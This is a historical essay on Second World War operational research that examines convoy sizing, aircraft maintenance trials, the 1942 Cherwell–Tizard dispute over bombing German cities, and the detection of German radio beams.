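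Pooling the escorts offered a further gain, which *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack* (Lloyd, MacKay and Price, 2025) explains by comparing a convoy's area with its perimeter. If four convoys each have 20 ships, 4 escorts and a perimeter of 16 miles, each escort guards 4 miles. Combining them into one convoy of 80 ships with 16 escorts quadruples the area but only doubles the perimeter, to 32 miles, so each escort guards 2 miles.

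Suppose eight U-boats attack in either case, and each one that gets past the escorts sinks one ship. If half get past the thinner screens, they sink four ships. With escorts twice as close together, only a quarter get through, and they sink two. This halves each ship's risk of being sunk. U-boats also make fewer attacks because they have fewer convoys to find.

McCue says that another analyst supplied this explanation after Blackett found the pattern in the data. The American figures do not test the explanation, because the large convoys had hardly any more escorts than the small ones. According to the chapter, the losses were also, "fortunately", too small to be unquestionably statistically significant.

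Large convoys delayed ships, which had to wait in port while the convoys assembled. In the chapter's example, a ship spends 10 days at sea on each trip, plus 15 days in port when convoys have 30 ships or 20 days when they have 90. The larger convoys therefore lengthen each trip from 25 days to 30, which is worthwhile only if they save enough ships.

The Admiralty accepted Blackett's advice to use large convoys, and McCue says a dramatic fall in losses followed. But by the spring of 1943 the Allies also had more escorts, better radar and more aircraft over the Atlantic. In May alone they sank 42 U-boats. The statistical case for large convoys was good, but the fall in losses does not show how much the convoys' size helped.

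In *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*, Waters (2023) says that what Blackett's team laboured to prove in early 1943 had been common knowledge among English and Dutch commanders from the seventeenth century to the early nineteenth. Waters, who wrote the navy's staff history of the campaign, also found a mathematical study of convoy defence in the Admiralty's vaults. Lieutenant Commander Appleyard, an electrical engineer in peacetime, had written it during the First World War. Appleyard did not work alongside the people who ran the convoys, and nobody acted on his study after the Admiralty printed it in early 1918.

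The advice also depended on how U-boats attacked. Their captains usually slipped inside a convoy and picked out single ships. If they had stayed outside and fired together into the convoy as a whole, a large convoy would have been an easier target. Lloyd and colleagues simulated such an attack on convoy SC107, which lost 15 ships to 14 U-boats over four days in November 1942. In the simulation, 16 U-boats sank 29 ships with a single round of salvos. Naval staff had described this tactic in September 1940, and Blackett's directorate later studied other ways U-boats might attack together. The German navy, which had no comparable research group, never adopted it.

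### Getting more flying from the same aircraft

Coastal Command was short of aircraft for hunting U-boats, so it asked its scientists how to get more flying out of them. Williams began the work in 1942, and Cecil Gordon, a biologist, supervised it. They counted the hours each aircraft spent flying, under repair, waiting for parts, or ready but idle.

The RAF assigned mechanics to a squadron according to how many aircraft it had. Gordon's group found that the work depended on how many hours the aircraft flew, and that having nearly all of them ready to fly could mean the squadron was flying too little. Suppose a squadron's mechanics can repair the wear from six flights a day. If it flies only four, nearly all its aircraft will be ready, but a third of the mechanics' time will be wasted. If it flies six, fewer aircraft will be ready, but more will be out over the sea.

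The section tested this on No. 502 Squadron, which flew Whitley bombers. It flew whenever the weather allowed, adding one flight per flyable day until an aircraft was always waiting for a mechanic. An observer recorded the state of every aircraft each half-hour. The scientists also recorded how the men spent their time, to see whether one trade was holding up the rest.

In three of the trial's five months, the squadron flew 61 per cent more per aircraft than its own previous best. It also beat by 79 per cent the best average any squadron had achieved over a single period. The command then adopted the system, and the scientists helped design the staff arrangements for running it.

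Of the three studies, this one provides the clearest evidence that the scientists produced a measured gain. They predicted the result, changed the flying plan while leaving the maintenance organisation almost unchanged, and compared the outcome with the squadron's best earlier performance. However, the trial involved only one squadron, which knew it was taking part in a trial, and the 61 per cent figure covers only the three good months.

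### The limits of calculation

The scientists had more trouble when they moved from advising on how to use aircraft to advising on where to send them. Coastal Command and Bomber Command wanted the same long-range aircraft. Coastal Command's scientists found that threatened convoys lost 75 ships over 43 days without air cover, while similar convoys lost 24 over 38 days with it. At the rate without cover, the second group would have lost about 66. After adding the benefit of U-boats sunk, they estimated that each aircraft saved an average of 16 ships over its working life.

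It also argued for patrols over the Bay of Biscay, which U-boats crossed on their way from French ports to the Atlantic. Williams predicted the number of sightings by multiplying the area the aircraft searched by the number of surfaced U-boats per square mile. For example, aircraft that search a strip 5 miles wide for 1,000 hours at 120 miles an hour cover 600,000 square miles. If there is one surfaced U-boat per 20,000 square miles, they should make 30 sightings. If they make only 15, either the crews are missing U-boats or the U-boats are spotting the aircraft first and diving.

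John Slessor, who led Coastal Command in 1943, strengthened the Biscay patrols but refused to take aircraft from convoys or from the bombing of Germany. He later wrote that nobody could forecast a battle "by doing sums". Between May and early August, aircraft sank 28 U-boats in the campaign and damaged 22. Then the U-boats went back to crossing underwater, and 32 of them crossed without loss in August. McCue judges the forecasts more right than wrong, but says the allocation of bombers was so entangled in disputes between services and allies that Blackett's analysis could not influence it. American demands about how the RAF should use American-built aircraft did more to settle the allocation.

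### Place, timing and status

Blackett's argument for working close to operations got some support in 1943, when Fighter Command's section moved from Stanmore to Garston, near Watford. Its work soon got worse away from the operations and intelligence branches, and the headquarters later took it back. The move may not fully explain the decline, because the section had lost Larnder, its first head, to Coastal Command at the end of 1942, and heavy routine statistical work had already diluted its staff. The Air Ministry's history nonetheless treats the episode as proof that scientists had to share the life of the command.

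Scientists could also miss a decision even when they worked in the same building as the commanders. In the early days at Coastal Command, the decision to go ahead with a 600-pound bomb to replace the 250-pound depth charge was made at a meeting none of them attended. The official history calls this almost certainly a mistake. The depth charge remained the best weapon of its type throughout the war, and if the command had needed a replacement, a 100-pound bomb would have been better.

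In the Middle East, the scientists' help came too late. Their section reached full strength only after the Battle of El Alamein in late 1942, but air operations had been most intense and important during the preparations for the battle.

Staff officers who found the scientists useful tended to give them routine statistics to compile, which took up much of the time of Fighter Command's section. Coastal Command gave this work to a separate statistical section, and Bomber Command used a small subsection with punched-card machines. Coastal Command never had more than about 25 scientists, six of whom were, or later became, fellows of the Royal Society.

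The scientists disagreed about whether to remain civilians. Many thought civilian status protected their impartiality. The head of Fighter Command's section replied that senior officers would listen to anyone who knew his job, and that joining the RAF would solve problems with pay, transport and compensation for injuries. Overseas, scientists wore uniform and held honorary commissions, partly in case the enemy captured them. The head of the Mediterranean section disliked this because airmen talked less freely to someone in an officer's uniform.

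### The American group

The US Navy organised its scientists around a problem instead of a headquarters. At the navy's request, a civilian agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, set up the Anti-Submarine Warfare Operations Research Group in 1942 under the physicist Philip Morse, and paid for it. The navy assigned the group to the headquarters of the fleet's commander-in-chief. The group worked for both the navy and the army's air forces, and by the RAF's account, the airmen co-operated at least as well as the sailors.

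This arrangement addressed a weakness in the British one. RAF sections answered to separate commanders, and by mid-1943 they were suffering because no one co-ordinated them. The history gives planned flying and maintenance as an example of work that needed more unified direction. Coastal Command's commander faced a related problem. He could change his crews' tactics, but he could not order the Admiralty to supply the better explosive filling he wanted, and Coastal Command waited a long time for it.

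The Americans also worked differently from Blackett's group, which usually began with the numbers. When the navy showed Morse's team a room full of reports on submarine actions, the scientists asked to think about the problem before reading them. They spent a week on a mathematical theory of search and then used the records to fill in the numbers. McCue observes that in both countries the scientists found the best questions themselves, and a group that only answered requests would have missed them.

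There is no good way to tell which organisation worked better, because both groups fought the same U-boats and shared their findings. Sternhell and Thorndike did not try to divide the credit between the two groups.

### The five questions

The heads of RAF sections had direct access to their commanders, which mattered because they lacked seniority. For most of the war, the head of a home section ranked with a wing commander, below the heads of the air staff's branches. His second title, scientific adviser to the commander-in-chief, let him bypass them. Larnder compared the section's freedom to that of a court jester, who could say what nobody else dared. He told his staff to use it sparingly and to attach the comments of the branches concerned before sending a report to the commander-in-chief. Access did not guarantee candour. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who worked in Bomber Command's section,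 told Web of Stories that its head never said anything his commander did not want to hear.

The sections' greatest advantage was their access to data. The scientists could read existing reports and ask crews for new information when the reports were poor. Without the photographs, Coastal Command would have kept basing its plans on the crews' own estimates of how accurately they aimed.

Commanders sponsored the scientists, and their attitude largely decided how well the scientists got on with staff. Several praised the scientists warmly. In a dispatch printed in The Gazette, Sholto Douglas credited those at Fighter Command with many improvements in the use of radar information. Slessor thought operational research essential to an air force, though he objected to scientists forecasting battles. A commander's support was enough to change tactics or a flying plan, but not to settle a dispute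 between commands.

The scientists could run quick tests most easily where the same event happened often. No. 502 Squadron produced useful figures every day. Attacks on U-boats were less frequent and rarely succeeded, so the scientists needed months of records to see a difference, and by then the enemy might have changed tactics.

Independent review was the weakest part of the system. Donald Bennett, who led the force that marked targets for Bomber Command, complained that scientists tended to start with preconceived ideas and then set out to prove them. Results in action could expose a bad tactical idea, and staff officers could object to it. But no outside group was assigned to review a section's work, and commands controlled what outsiders saw. Larnder gave the example of a study that found the best way to use a piece of equipment and also found that the command had been using it poorly.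 He wrote that the version for other commands should leave readers unable to work out the second finding.

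## Why did a mistaken estimate prevail in the bombing dispute of 1942?

Coastal Command's crews misjudged their aim by tens of yards, but in the summer of 1941 many of Bomber Command's crews were missing by miles, and their commanders did not know how large the errors were. On 9 July the Air Ministry told Bomber Command to attack railway yards in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, by moonlight. The Ministry assumed that the bombs would fall an average of 600 yards from the target.

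Frederick Lindemann, now Lord Cherwell and Churchill's personal scientific adviser, doubted the crews' accuracy. His quarrel with Tizard had broken up the air defence committee five years earlier. He also ran a statistical section that worked for Churchill alone. When Churchill became prime minister in 1940, he kept the section outside the normal machinery of government. *F.A. Lindemann, Lord Cherwell* (Centre for Scientific Archives, 2024) quotes the section's duties, which included answering Churchill's questions about figures at short notice and reading other departments' economic papers for points Churchill might raise.

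### What the photographs showed

In August 1941 an official named Butt, from the War Cabinet secretariat, investigated the bombing on Cherwell's behalf. Some bombers carried cameras, and anyone who could match a photograph to a map knew where the aircraft had been. Butt studied 633 photographs from June and July and compared them with what the crews had reported. He counted an attack as successful if the aircraft came within five miles of its target, which allowed it to be anywhere in a circle of nearly 80 square miles. Webster and Frankland give his results for crews who said they had attacked their targets:

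| Attacks | Share that came within five miles |
|---|---|
| All targets | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| The Ruhr | 1 in 10 |
| Any target, full moon | 2 in 5 |
| Any target, no moon | 1 in 15 |

About a third of the 6,103 aircraft sent out did not claim to have reached their targets. Only about one in five of all the aircraft sent out came within five miles of their targets.

Senior officers objected. Robert Saundby, the chief staff officer at Bomber Command, said that the weather had been unusually bad, that the photographs covered only a tenth of the flights, and that squadron commanders tended to give cameras to the crews they trusted least. (Arthur Harris, who later led the command, thought they gave them to the best crews.) Butt pointed out that nearly half the photographs were not taken at the moment of bombing. But these objections could not explain errors so large. Even if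 crews over the Ruhr had done twice as well as Butt thought, four out of five who claimed success would have missed by more than five miles.

Cherwell told Churchill that the figures, "however inaccurate", were striking enough to prove the need for better navigation. He wanted expert crews to fly ahead and light fires for the others to aim at. He also pressed for the early use of Gee, a radio system that let navigators work out where they were up to about 300 miles from its transmitters. Cherwell had used his position to test the RAF's claims against its own records, and he had been right. Webster and Frankland consider the investigation a service to Bomber Command "second to none".

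### The decision to bomb cities

If crews could not find a railway yard at night, cities were the only targets big enough to find. By September 1941, Air Ministry planners had a scheme for attacking them. They based it on the German raid on Coventry in November 1940, in which bombers dropped about one ton of bombs for every 800 inhabitants. They estimated that activity in the city fell by 63 per cent the next morning and took 35 days to recover. They thought six such raids over six months would leave a town beyond recovery.

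The planners wanted to do this to 43 German towns with 15 million people. Raiding each town once a month would require 18,750 tons of bombs on target. They assumed only one aircraft in four would find its target, so the force would have to carry 75,000 tons a month. That would take 4,000 bombers, many times the number Britain had.

Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, told Churchill that such a force could break Germany in six months. Churchill replied that it was "very disputable" whether bombing alone would decide the war, since the British had so far found raids less damaging than they had feared. Portal answered that Britain had committed its plans and factories to bombing, and that if Churchill no longer believed in it, he needed another strategy. Churchill said he still wanted the largest possible bomber force, but he objected to "placing unbounded confidence in this means of attack"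 and to expressing that confidence in arithmetic.

After Bomber Command lost 37 of the 400 aircraft it sent out on 7 November, the cabinet ordered it to save its strength for the spring. On 14 February 1942 the Air Ministry lifted this restriction with a directive that made the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers, the main target. To avoid confusion, Portal wrote the next day that crews should aim at built-up areas and not at the dockyards or aircraft factories within them. Harris took command a week later.

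The future of the bombing campaign was still in doubt. The Admiralty wanted eight or more bomber squadrons for patrols over the Atlantic and Indian Oceans. On 25 February Stafford Cripps, who had just joined the War Cabinet, told the Commons that the government was reviewing the use of heavy bombers now that Russia and the United States were in the war. Ministers had to decide how much of the country's production to put into bombers and how many bombers to send over Germany.

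### Cherwell's arithmetic

Cherwell's dehousing paper of 30 March was a short minute to Churchill. It offered what he called a simple method of estimating what bombing could do, and the calculation went roughly as follows:

1. A bomber would make nearly 14 flights before the enemy shot it down, carrying about 3 tons each time. It would therefore carry about 40 tons in its life.
2. Factories would deliver about 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. Together they would carry 400,000 tons.
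3. If half of this fell on built-up areas, the towns would receive 200,000 tons.
4. Studies of raids on Birmingham, Hull and elsewhere showed that one ton on a built-up area demolished 20 to 40 homes and made 100 to 200 people homeless. So 200,000 tons would make 20 to 40 million people homeless.
5. About 22 million Germans lived in the 58 towns with more than 100,000 inhabitants.

Even the lower figure in the fourth step was nine-tenths of the people in those towns. Cherwell concluded that most of them, about a third of all Germans, would lose their homes, and that there seemed "little doubt that this would break the spirit of the people". He had left out fire damage and the 6,000 heavy bombers that the Americans expected to build, so he could reasonably think his estimate was cautious.

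Portal and Archibald Sinclair, the air minister, found the calculation "simple, clear and convincing". But they told Churchill that it would hold only if factories produced the bombers, the bombers survived 13 or 14 flights, half the bombs hit their targets, and no one diverted the force to other work. They supported the argument even though they had identified nearly all its weak points.

### Tizard's arithmetic

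Tizard sent his criticism to Cherwell and Sinclair on 20 April. The official programme, less the aircraft promised to Coastal Command, came to 8,115 bombers. Factories usually delivered about 85 per cent of what they promised, so he expected about 7,000. He also noticed that if every bomber flew 14 times before mid-1943, the enemy would have shot down the whole production by then, and Britain's force would be no larger than at the start. Britain could keep a reasonable force only if its bombers carried far fewer bombs in total over that period, and he put that total at half of Cherwell's.

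He then argued that crews would not easily find the large towns at night under fire, since Gee had a limited range and the Germans would soon learn to jam it. New radar aids would probably not arrive until April 1943. He thought it unsafe to count on more than a quarter of the bombs finding their targets, the same share that the Air Ministry's planners had assumed in September.

Tizard stopped at the tonnage. The last row of the table applies Cherwell's own figures for homelessness to it.

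| | Cherwell | Tizard |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers delivered by mid-1943 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Average load each carries in that time | 40 tons | about 29 tons |
| Total carried | 400,000 tons | 200,000 tons |
| Share falling on built-up areas | 50% | 25% |
| Total falling on built-up areas | 200,000 tons | 50,000 tons |
| People made homeless, at 100 to 200 per ton | 20 to 40 million | 5 to 10 million |

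Each of Tizard's changes at most halves the estimate, but together they divide it by four. An extract on Spartacus Educational's *Henry Tizard* page gives the more familiar version, in which Tizard thought the estimate five times too high and Blackett, at the Admiralty, thought it six times too high. Blackett later said the main mistake was to assume that bombers yet to leave the factories would have dropped all their bombs by the end of the period. This is close to Tizard's point about the force left over.

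One more modest change widens the gap between the estimates from a factor of four to a factor of five or six. Tizard thought it neither wise nor possible to use every heavy bomber against German towns. If a fifth of the effort went elsewhere, the towns would receive 40,000 tons of bombs, a fifth of Cherwell's figure. If a third went elsewhere, they would receive about 33,000 tons, or a sixth. In June 1942 Harris complained that only about half of his command's effort was going into the strategic attack on Germany. At that rate the towns would receive 25,000 tons, an eighth of what Cherwell expected.

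Webster and Frankland point out another mistake. One ton may make 100 people homeless, but 40 tons will not necessarily make 4,000 people homeless, because some bombs will fall on houses already destroyed. If the bombs fell at random over the 58 towns, and each ton would make 100 people homeless in an undamaged district, 200,000 tons would make about 13 million people homeless instead of 20 million.

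Tizard told Sinclair, "I don't disagree fundamentally with the bombing policy", but he thought bombing could be decisive only with a force like the 4,000 bombers the RAF had once asked for. Britain would not have that force even by 1943. If it concentrated on bombing in the meantime, he wrote, "we may lose the war in other ways". He wanted more aircraft to attack enemy warships.

Cherwell replied two days later that he had used the round figure of 10,000 partly to save the prime minister from doing arithmetic. He hardly defended the details, saying he had only meant to show that bombing could do a great deal of damage and that even on Tizard's figures the effect on Germany would be "catastrophic". In his reply on 30 April, Sinclair agreed that bombing would be decisive only with a much stronger force, but thought that it could already make an important contribution alongside other operations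 (Zuckerman Archive, *Letter, Sir Archibald Sinclair to Henry Tizard, 30/4/42*). On that view, a minister could accept Tizard's calculations and still continue the bombing.

### From lost homes to lost morale

Both men concentrated on how many bombs would fall on German towns. Cherwell's argument then relied on a more doubtful claim, that people who lost their homes would lose the will to fight.

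Cherwell's evidence came from a survey of Hull and Birmingham run by Solly Zuckerman, an anatomist who studied the effects of bombs. According to *War on fear* (Burney, 2012), Zuckerman remembered proposing the survey in late August 1941, after Cherwell asked for a more objective basis for area bombing, but a note in his papers from about 12 August already suggests a study of how people behaved in raids, for civil defence. The survey thus served both to protect British civilians and to help plan attacks on German civilians.

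Hull was a good place to look for harm to morale because raids had already damaged about half its housing. Between November 1941 and January 1942, Zuckerman's team interviewed about 900 dock workers chosen at random. Zuckerman distrusted people's accounts of their own fear, so a psychiatrist, Russell Fraser, designed questions about physical symptoms of anxiety and changes in sleep, drinking and smoking. The team looked for anxiety that lasted into the day, since the raids came at night.

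The survey found no panic or breakdown of morale in either city. Cherwell took its figures for houses destroyed per ton, and he told Churchill that people seemed to mind losing their homes more than losing friends or even relatives. He added that Hull had shown "signs of strain" after losing only a tenth of its houses. He expected bombers to do ten times as much harm to each large German town, and morale there to collapse as a result.

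No one had studied a city that had lost most of its homes, so evidence from a strained city could not show whether a much more heavily bombed one would give up. Portal had told Churchill in October that, according to informed opinion, German morale was much weaker than British morale, but he offered no comparable survey of Germans. Tizard did not challenge this part of the argument. Webster and Frankland think he too underestimated how well the Germans would endure bombing.

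### The judge's inquiry

On 16 April, before Tizard had sent his criticism, the government asked a judge, John Singleton, what bombing Germany at the greatest possible strength would achieve in 6, 12 and 18 months. The idea seems to have come from Portal. Singleton had already investigated the probable strength of the German air force, and he belonged to neither side in the dispute.

Singleton reported on 20 May and did not answer the question. Experts disagreed about how much production Britain had lost in the German raids of 1940 and 1941 and about how the raids had affected morale. Singleton did not decide who was right, so he had no baseline for judging the attack on Germany. He doubted Gee would be as effective as its supporters hoped. He thought bombing alone would not win the war, but that it might be decisive if Russia held out.

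Both sides found support in Singleton's report. Dudley Pound, the head of the navy, used it in June to argue for more aircraft at sea. Portal replied that it proved nothing, because it reached no conclusions. Singleton was independent, but he had five weeks and no way to generate new evidence, and he did not use the evidence he had to narrow the range of likely results. He could at least have said whether a quarter or a half was the more reasonable guess for the share of bombs landing on target.

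Ten days after the report, Harris sent about a thousand bombers to Cologne, and photographs showed heavy damage to about a third of the city. The raid impressed politicians and the public far more than any calculation had. But Harris had reached that number by borrowing crews and aircraft from training units. His normal force in 1942 rarely had many more than 400 bombers, and he could not repeat such raids regularly without wrecking the training of new crews.

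### How the estimates turned out

Cherwell had written that the 58 towns "should be easy to find and hit" with modern equipment. On the night of 22 April, 69 aircraft went to Cologne with orders to bomb using Gee alone. Some bombs landed in the city and others as far as ten miles away, according to the Canadian official history.

Bomber Command's scientists measured the share of aircraft sent out that reached the target area. The Air Ministry history compares the seven months before crews began using Gee in March 1942 with the first five months afterwards. The share rose from 33 to 44 per cent against German coastal towns, which were the easiest targets to find, and from 23 to 29 per cent against inland targets outside the Ruhr. Tizard's estimate of a quarter was therefore much closer than Cherwell's estimate of a half for most of Germany. Accuracy improved greatly in 1943, but by then most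 of the period covered by Cherwell's forecast had passed.

After the war, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that bombing had made 7.5 million Germans homeless. That figure covers the whole war and includes American bombing, whereas Cherwell had expected about 20 million by the middle of 1943. Even the range of 5 to 10 million in the last row of the table was probably too high for that date, because the heaviest bombing came later. According to the extract on Spartacus Educational, Cherwell's estimate was ten times too high. This is plausible, but the extract doesn't show the calculation. The survey also found that bombing had lowered Germans' morale but that they had mostly kept working.

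Bombing may still have been useful even though Cherwell's forecast was wrong. Webster and Frankland document the failures of the early campaign at length, but still judge that the British and American bomber forces together were decisively important in defeating Germany. *The area bombing of Germany in World War II* (2017) concludes that attacks on cities did limited damage to the war economy and to workers' morale. The dispute depends partly on what else the same aircraft and factories could have been used for. Neither judgement makes Cherwell's forecast correct, because it gave both a quantity and a date.

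### Why the estimate prevailed

The most familiar explanation is that Cherwell had influence with Churchill, and it is partly right. Webster and Frankland say he had much more than Tizard did. Cherwell sent his minute directly to the prime minister, who forwarded it on 9 April to the Defence Committee, the ministers and service chiefs who directed the war. Tizard sent his reply to Cherwell and to the minister whose campaign the estimate supported.

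But Churchill was not naive about bombing forecasts. He had rejected a more elaborate one from Portal six months earlier, and he approved the Singleton inquiry after reading Cherwell's minute. He had also begun to favour the bombers before Cherwell wrote. Harris's crews burned much of the old port of Lübeck on the night of 28 March, and the next day Churchill told President Roosevelt that he found it "very hard" to take six squadrons away from Harris, who was doing so well.

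The lack of an independent check better explains how the numbers prevailed. In an early check on 2 April, J. W. Baker, the Air Ministry's director of bomber operations, compared Cherwell's estimate of the tonnage needed with one by Arthur Tedder, another senior RAF officer. He found only slight differences and agreed that 250,000 tons would be enough, according to the Zuckerman Archive's *Minute, J.W. Baker to Norman Bottomley, 2/4/42*. But Baker ran the directorate that had produced the Coventry plan, so he was hardly neutral. Comparing estimates of the tonnage needed to defeat Germany also couldn't show whether crews could deliver it.

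Tizard's paper gave the estimate a real check within three weeks, but nobody had to respond to it before the government acted. Nobody in the dispute was entirely neutral. Tizard wanted more aircraft for the war at sea, and Blackett worked for the Admiralty, which was demanding them. Ministers could therefore easily dismiss the scientists' doubts as part of the contest between the navy and the RAF.

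Cherwell's minute could not have persuaded Britain to bomb cities, because the directive was already six weeks old when he wrote it and the planning behind the directive was older still. Webster and Frankland think he added little that was new, but that his support did much to protect the bombing campaign when its critics were strongest. His support did not win every argument, and Bomber Command still gave up six squadrons to Coastal Command in 1942.

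Britain also had no other obvious way to attack Germany itself. In July 1941 the heads of the three services declared that only heavy bombers could create the conditions for an army to return to the continent. By 1942 the Russian and American armies offered another route to victory, but the Americans were not ready and the Russians badly needed help. The RAF also argued that a change of policy would disrupt war production. These commitments probably did more than Cherwell to keep the campaign going. His position helps explain why ministers saw his figures instead of better ones.

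### Snow's version

Snow presented the dispute as a story about a bad adviser. In *Science and Government*, as quoted on the website Just Quotes, he wrote that Cherwell, "a member of the Cabinet", gave it a paper in early 1942 saying that bombers must aim essentially at "German working-class houses". The Spectator's *Salesmen in Power* (1961) praised the book for its "commendable brevity and balance".

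Webster and Frankland printed the minute in full in the same year, and it does not match Snow's description. Cherwell, who did not become a minister until December 1942, addressed it to Churchill, not to the cabinet. He wrote about dwellings and built-up areas but did not mention working-class houses. He also did not set a policy, since the Air Ministry had already done so. Snow was more accurate about the campaign as a whole, because the Air Ministry's planners had written in April 1941 of attacking "large working class and industrial areas".

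Snow and Blackett both sided with Tizard in 1942. Blackett gave his own account in a 1960 lecture in Tizard's memory, and some later historians regard both men's versions as myth-making by the losing side. That is a reason to be cautious about their heroes and villains, but it does not affect the arithmetic, which anyone can check from the documents. *The area bombing of Germany in World War II* argues, without relying on a clash of personalities, that misapplied operational research helped to justify the campaign.

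### Bomber Command's own scientists

Bomber Command's operational research section might have tested Cherwell's assumptions from inside. The command formed the section in September 1941, the month Cherwell told Churchill about plans for a small branch to continue work like Butt's. B. G. Dickins, the scientist from the Biggin Hill trials, led the section.

The section used crews' reports, photographs taken during bombing, and daylight photographs of the damage. It soon found one reason for the results Butt had reported. In a sample of 178 flights from 1941, 61 per cent of navigators never managed to fix their position. Crews who reached the target area by dead reckoning (calculating position from speed, heading and time) had spent an average of 19 minutes searching for it.

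The section's best idea concerned Oboe, a system in which two ground stations measured an aircraft's distance and signalled when it should drop its bombs. Each pair of stations could guide only one aircraft at a time, so Oboe seemed useful mainly against small targets such as warships. Dickins suggested that a few aircraft with Oboe should drop markers for the rest to aim at. Headquarters strongly backed the idea. An attack on Essen in March 1943 was a great success, and the section estimated that raids led by Oboe in the first half of that year were at least three times as effective as earlier raids led by specialist target-marking crews.

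This supports those who say that Harris valued his scientists. It is also compatible with Freeman Dyson's recollection that the head of the section never told his commander anything unwelcome, since a commander may be delighted with advice on how to hit cities and not want to hear whether he should be attacking them. Dyson joined only in 1943, however, so he could not have seen what happened in the spring of 1942. The section's reports on raids had a restricted circulation within the command, so critics outside could not readily see its measurements of accuracy.

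*The area bombing of Germany in World War II* questions how independent the section could be when Harris held such fixed views. It also argues that civilian scientists were decisive both times Bomber Command had to turn from cities to other targets, for the war against the U-boats and for the invasion of Normandy. The claim about the U-boats is hard to reconcile with McCue's view that Blackett's analysis could not influence the allocation of bombers. In both cases, though, the scientists who pressed for the change did not work for Harris.

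### The five questions

| Question | Cherwell | Tizard | Bomber Command's research section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access? | Yes, to Churchill. | Not in this dispute. He wrote to Sinclair and Cherwell. | Yes, to Harris, through Dickins. |
| Data access? | Yes. He could commission studies such as Butt's. | Good on production. He had to estimate future accuracy. | Excellent on raids, but not on German morale. |
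| A sponsor with power to act? | Churchill, who circulated the minute despite his doubts about such forecasts. | None who would change the policy. | Harris, for improving raids. |
| Quick tests against results? | For accuracy, but not for morale. | For accuracy, within months. | Yes, after almost every raid. |
| An independent check? | Tizard's, which had no power to delay a decision. | Cherwell disputed his conclusion but had a stake in it. | None with a duty to question the strategy. |

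Cherwell was the adviser behind both the Butt Report and the dehousing paper, and he had the same access and the same sponsor for each. The Butt Report used photographs to check the RAF's beliefs about its own performance. The dehousing paper made a forecast that the RAF wanted to believe, and nobody with authority over the decision made Cherwell defend it line by line.

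## How were disputes between advisers settled when a deadline forced a choice?

In three other wartime disputes, rival advisers put their cases directly to someone who could decide. The disputes were about German radio beams in June 1940, a German long-range rocket in 1943 and 1944, and what to bomb before the Normandy landings.

### Radio beams over England

In June 1940 R. V. Jones was a 28-year-old physicist in the Air Ministry's intelligence branch. Papers from two German bombers had mentioned a device code-named Knickebein ("crooked leg"). German bombers also carried a radio receiver for landing in bad weather, and engineers at Farnborough, the aircraft research centre, found it much more sensitive than landing required. Jones recalled this clue in a lecture published in the first *Proceedings* of the Royal Air Force Historical Society (1987).

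On 12 June the head of the RAF's listening service showed Jones a decoded message that placed Knickebein near Retford, in the English Midlands. Jones concluded that a transmitter at Cleves, on Germany's western border, was sending a narrow beam across England. A pilot could follow it until he met a second beam, which would signal when to drop his bombs.

Lindemann, now Churchill's scientific adviser, objected that afternoon that the waves would not bend round the Earth, according to HistoryNet. The suspected wavelength was about 10 metres, and waves that short travel in nearly straight lines, so they pass higher above the ground as the Earth curves away. If they did not bend at all, a bomber at 20,000 feet could receive the signal only within about 185 miles of a 100-foot aerial. Derby is about 330 miles from Cleves, so a bomber over Derby would have had to fly at nearly 68,000 feet to receive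 a signal from there.

The next day, Jones showed Lindemann calculations by Thomas Eckersley, of the Marconi radio company, which indicated that the waves would bend far enough. Lindemann withdrew his objection and wrote to Churchill about the danger. Others still doubted it, including a leading authority on radio waves.

Churchill called a meeting for 21 June with the air minister and the heads of the RAF. Jones arrived late, realised that the others had not grasped the evidence, and spent 20 minutes explaining it. Tizard strongly opposed his conclusions. Churchill asked what they should do, and Jones proposed sending up aircraft to look for the beams and then finding ways to disrupt them.

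ibiblio's *The Battle of Britain*, a chapter of the official history of Britain's home defences, explains why this was hard to refuse. Jones might be wrong, but if he was right, German crews could find British towns on the darkest nights. A search needed only a few flights. Even so, signals officers nearly cancelled it that same afternoon. They gave way when Jones said he would make sure the prime minister knew who had countermanded his orders, according to the NSA's *Beams from Germany*.

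Accounts differ over whether the successful flight left that evening or the next day. ibiblio's *The Blitz*, from a history of the RAF, describes how the crew of an Anson, a small twin-engined aircraft, carried a type of receiver that American police used. They knew from Jones's evidence where to fly and which frequencies to try. They heard dashes, which merged into a continuous note about 20 miles north of their airfield in Huntingdonshire. The beam was less than half a mile wide and passed over Derby, where Rolls-Royce made aero engines. The crew were flying at 10,000 feet, some 270 miles from Cleves, about twice as far as a signal could have reached in a straight line.

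This result settled the dispute because nothing else could plausibly explain such a beam. A failed search would have settled much less. The RAF had already looked without success, and the Germans might have switched the transmitter off, so Jones could have asked for another flight even if the critics pointed to the failure.

The RAF formed No. 80 Wing in July to disrupt the beams, at first with jammers made from hospital heat-treatment equipment. The wing was ready when heavy night raids began in September. Jones had won that argument, but his advice still met resistance. In January 1941 he reported that jamming of a second German system, the X-beams, had been almost entirely ineffective, and the staff responsible got his report withdrawn for a time.

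Tizard's doubts were understandable. One person at the meeting asked why German crews would need a beam when British pilots managed without one. Jones later said that Tizard, too, had thought British bombers were finding their targets by the stars and dead reckoning. The Butt Report disproved that belief in 1941.

The mistake damaged Tizard's standing with the prime minister. Two years later, Lindemann told Jones that Churchill had said if they had listened to Tizard, "we should not have known about the beams". Lindemann was Tizard's rival, so he may have exaggerated the remark. Lindemann had at first made the same kind of mistake, but he looked at Eckersley's figures and changed his mind before the meeting.

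### The rocket that seemed too heavy

In December 1942 an agent reported that the Germans had tested a long-range rocket on the Baltic coast. By April 1943 the War Office had enough similar reports to warn the chiefs of staff, who wanted one person to lead the inquiry and chose Duncan Sandys, a junior minister and Churchill's son-in-law. According to a history on ibiblio, he had to find out whether such a rocket was possible, how far the Germans had got and what Britain should do. He had the power to override government departments.

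Jones and his colleagues would have preferred to learn more before anyone raised the alarm. According to ibiblio's *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, another chapter of the home-defence history, a scientist used to weighing intelligence was more likely to work out what the rocket was like, but a minister could get defences started before anyone knew that.

The inquiry soon went wrong over the rocket's weight. British experts knew about rockets that burned cordite, a solid explosive, and had paid little attention to liquid fuels. The War Office's first paper seems to have assumed a solid fuel without saying so, so readers had no reason to question the assumption.

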